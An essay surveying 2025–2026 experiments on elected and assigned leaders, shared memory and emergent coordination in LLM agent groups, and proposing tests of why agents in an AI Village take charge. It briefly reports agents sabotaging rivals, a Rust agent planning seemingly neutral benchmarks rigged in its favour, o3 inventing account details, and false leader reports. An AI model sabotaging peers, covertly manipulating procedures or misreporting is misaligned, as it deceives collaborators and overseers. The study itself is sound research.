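The largest measured benefit of leadership comes from a simulation. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, had groups of agents harvest a shared stock, much like fish in a lake, for up to six cycles. In each cycle:

1. Four candidates each write a policy for managing the stock.
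2. The other agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes becomes leader.
3. Every agent, candidates included, privately decides how much to take, with the winning policy in its prompt.
4. The leader alone sees what each agent took. It writes a report, which may be false, and opens a discussion.
5. What is left of the stock grows by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a maximum. If too little is left, the simulation ends.

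Everyone does best in the long run by holding back, and each agent gains in the short run by taking more. The researchers define the most each agent can take while keeping the stock as full as possible as

ψ = (Sρ − M) / (kρ),

where S is the current stock, ρ the growth factor, M the maximum and k the number of agents. With a full stock of 100, growth by a factor of 2 and eight agents, ψ is 6.25. The group takes 50 units, and the other 50 double.

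The researchers ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using ten random seeds per setting. Most groups had eight agents and some had 20. Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total, a measure the researchers call social welfare, and survived 128.6% longer than groups without a leader.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
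| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |
| Fixed, average of four types | 167 | 3.8 |
| Fixed, prompted to value the group's gain | 221 | 5.8 |
| Fixed, prompted to compete | 101 | 1.1 |

Elections beat fixed leaders on average only because one of the four fixed types was a competitor that ruined the stock almost at once. Without that type, the fixed leaders averaged 189 in this setting, more than the elected ones. The vote was useful as protection against a bad leader, since voters seldom chose competitive candidates.

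The comparison with leaderless groups also has a weakness, because those groups contained only neutral agents, while half the agents in an eight-agent group with elections were candidates with assigned values. Some candidates were told to put others first and took little for themselves whether or not they won, so part of the gain may come from who was in the group.

The result transfers poorly to the Village for other reasons too. One model played every part in a given simulation, and the candidates' differences came from short descriptions in their prompts, whereas Village agents differ because they are separately trained models with long histories. The fishery had a single danger, which one simple rule could avert. Its leader also had an official position and information nobody else had. Village agents rarely compete for a common stock. They lose time by duplicating work and agreeing too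 readily, and a rule about restraint would not help with either.

Kozobarich describes an experiment in which organizing hindered the agents. The political scientist Andy Hall asked them to write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy. The Village's trackers and playbooks resemble Hall's constitution more than they do the fishery's harvest limits.

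### Eighty agents and a chief executive

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes closer to the Village's work. Its researchers had swarms of Claude agents build a browser-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository for 12 hours. The researchers varied the model, the number of agents from 10 to 80, and the prompt. One prompt told the agents to form teams, a second specified the teams, and a third named one agent as CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it.

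The prompts made little difference. Every version of the game was bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace no human could follow. This is evidence against the idea that a title alone fixes a group's output, but because every version failed, a chief executive might still help a group that is capable of the task.

Team size and model generation mattered much more than having a coordinator. As swarms grew from 10 agents to 80, the share of proposed code changes that agents merged fell steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 proposals respectively and closed few. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged reliably. The Village may therefore have been orderly in 2026 partly because newer models need less coordinating,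 whoever assigned the work.

Groups did better in a search for software vulnerabilities. Forty-five agents with a shared forum found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (units of text that a model processes), while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's finds lay outside the directories that the researchers had assigned to the independent agents, and within those directories the two methods used about the same number of tokens per find. The forum helped mainly by letting agents choose where to look and specialize. No agent had to wait for another, so the group had little need for a coordinator, although a separate arbiter agent ruled on which finds were valid.

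Agents without a coordinator do badly at pooling facts. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts all four knew favored the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among them. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. An agent that only collected what the others knew might be more useful than one that assigned tasks, but Anthropic did not test this.

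The same researchers also saw an agent gain authority by setting the procedure. They told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Many of the agents sabotaged their rivals. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents instead settled on a performance contest, and the Rust agent planned to propose measures that looked neutral but would favor Rust. The losers gave up their assignments. This resembles o3's voting rule of June 2025, but the Rust agent's reasoning records its motive.

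### One sentence in the prompt

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) shows how much group behavior can depend on routine wording, although no agent in the study gives orders. Four copies of a model each received a short arithmetic task and a store for saving notes. Two of them held complementary halves of one calculation. The prompts did not mention other agents and described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work. But all four shared it, so an agent could get the missing half only if its partner wrote it down and the agent then checked the store.

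With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, agents read one another's entries in 50 of 50 runs. When the researchers deleted the words "check your workspace again before submitting", this fell to 1 of 50. A colleague who independently rebuilt the experiment got the same two figures. Every agent whose calculation depended on a partner looked in the store at the start, when it was still empty. Nearly all of them looked again after their partner had written if they had been given those words, but none did without them, and in that case about half of the pairs wrote nothing.

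Models also differed when given identical wording. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 used other agents' entries in all 50 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all 40 valid runs, compared with 2 of 50 for Claude Sonnet 5 and none of 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using other agents' entries is not the same as directing those agents. Haiku 4.5 takes more orders than any other agent in #rest, and Sonnet 5 gives slightly more orders than it receives.

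When the researchers put the partner's result in the store beforehand, all four models they tested nearly always used it, including one that never wrote anything in the main experiment. The agents wrote just as often when the store was secretly private, so they were probably taking notes for themselves. Many of the records that agents in the Village seem to keep for the group could also begin as private notes that other agents happen to find and act on.

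The experiment used copies of one model at a time. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite work in which frontier agents coordinated well with copies of themselves and poorly with other models. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports the opposite for a different task, where the best teams of eight combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Both findings could be true if agents in mixed groups are worse at predicting one another's moves but better at catching one another's errors. Agents in the Village need to do both, so neither finding predicts how well a coordinator from one developer will manage agents from another.

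### Telling a team from a crowd

Agents that share a chat may still work without affecting one another. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, offers a way to test whether agents influence each other. In the experiment, ten agents each guess a number, and the sum must match a hidden target. They cannot talk or see one another's guesses, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react alike, the total swings back and forth, so they succeed by taking different roles.

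Riedl asks whether the state of the whole group predicts its future better than its members do separately. One of his measures is

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X of each agent now; V next),

where V is the group's error, X is one agent's guess, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. A positive S means that the group as a whole carries information that its members, taken one at a time, do not. He then scrambles the data in two ways. Swapping the agents' identities destroys stable roles, and shifting each agent's guesses in time destroys their adjustment to one another. A real team should score higher than its scrambled versions.

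He ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. Giving agents personas made them behave in more distinct and stable ways. Adding an instruction to think about what the others might do also made the groups settle into a stable joint pattern that followed the target. But groups under the three prompts did not differ significantly in how often they solved the game, so a group can act more like a team without getting better results.

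The method could show whether a Village organizer mattered. If a researcher shifted o3's instructions by a day in the records and the shifted instructions predicted its colleagues' next actions just as well, the colleagues were probably doing what they would have done anyway. This cannot be detected from AI Digest's follow-through rates. One Village may be too little data, however. On the measure above, only about 3.5% of Riedl's individual groups reached statistical significance, no more than chance would produce, and his evidence came from pooling hundreds of groups. Unlike Riedl's agents, the Village's agents also talk to each other, and their progress is harder to score than a sum.

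### Four explanations for the Village cases

An agent might take charge because of its model's disposition, its accumulated memory file, or the wording of its prompt, or because it arrived at the right moment.

Disposition and wording are the explanations with the best experimental support, and they seem to work together. The same sentence that moved GPT-6 Astra from 1 run to 50 had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 5. Wording could therefore help explain why o3 took charge and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not, even though all Village agents receive nearly the same prompt. Wording often has little effect, though, as with the CEO prompt in Anthropic's game.

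No outside experiment here varied months of accumulated memory, so the evidence that memory shapes behavior comes from the Village itself, and it is fairly good. Before the games contest, o3 had recorded its primary role as "Custodian" of the agents' benchmark scoresheet. Binksmith found that when the new goal began, o3 added it to its file without removing the old tasks, then spent almost the whole week looking for a spreadsheet from an earlier project, even after the staff reminded it of the goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior also changed with its memory, though the model stayed the same. The staff told it to assume by default that errors were its own, and it performed better while that instruction was at the top of its memory. After many rewritings the instruction lost its meaning, and Gemini went back to seeing bugs everywhere.

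Memory could also explain why DeepSeek-V3.2 became bossier in 2026, though there are other possible explanations. For o3, a disposition more likely came first, since the model invented account details even in a test without memories. Its memory file would then have turned that tendency into an ongoing role.

Order of arrival has the weakest support. The most persistent organizers, o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both joined groups that were already at work. Order may still matter within a single task, where agents often adopt the first confident plan. In an early version of Anthropic's game, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. Agents that similar need something to set them apart, and a head start of a few minutes might be enough.

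### A test that would separate them

Each explanation predicts something different if researchers change one condition and keep the goal and the other agents the same.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | The model in one seat, starting with an empty memory file | The same models take charge in run after run |
| Memory | The file: its own, an empty one, or another agent's with the names changed | The role follows the file into a different model |
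| Wording | Lines in the prompt about checking on others or keeping busy | Directing rises or falls in several models at once, or in one model only |
| Arrival | Whether the agent starts first, with the others, or a day later | Whoever starts first takes charge, whatever the model |

Crossing four models with three memory files, two prompts and three arrival times gives 72 combinations, too many to repeat with week-long goals. A goal that takes one afternoon would make the test practical, and researchers could begin by crossing model and prompt wording, because they interact. They would still need many runs. If an agent takes charge in ten runs out of ten, the lower bound of the 95% interval for its true rate is about 72%, rising to 93% with 50 out of 50.

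Testing whether the coordinator helps requires comparing four conditions with the same total computation: one agent alone, a group without a chat, a group with one, and a group whose chat program withholds the would-be coordinator's instructions from the other agents. In the last condition, that agent behaves as before, at least until it notices that nobody responds. The difference in results between the last two groups measures the value of its directions. People who do not know which group produced the work should score it, and the researchers should check claims of finished tasks against the command logs.

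AI Digest already has much of what a first trial would need. According to Tekofsky, retired agents can return with their memory intact. The staff could bring o3 back twice among the same agents, once with its old memory and once with an empty one. If o3 starts handing out work only when it has its old memory, the habit came mostly from that memory. If it does so both times, the habit probably comes from the model itself.
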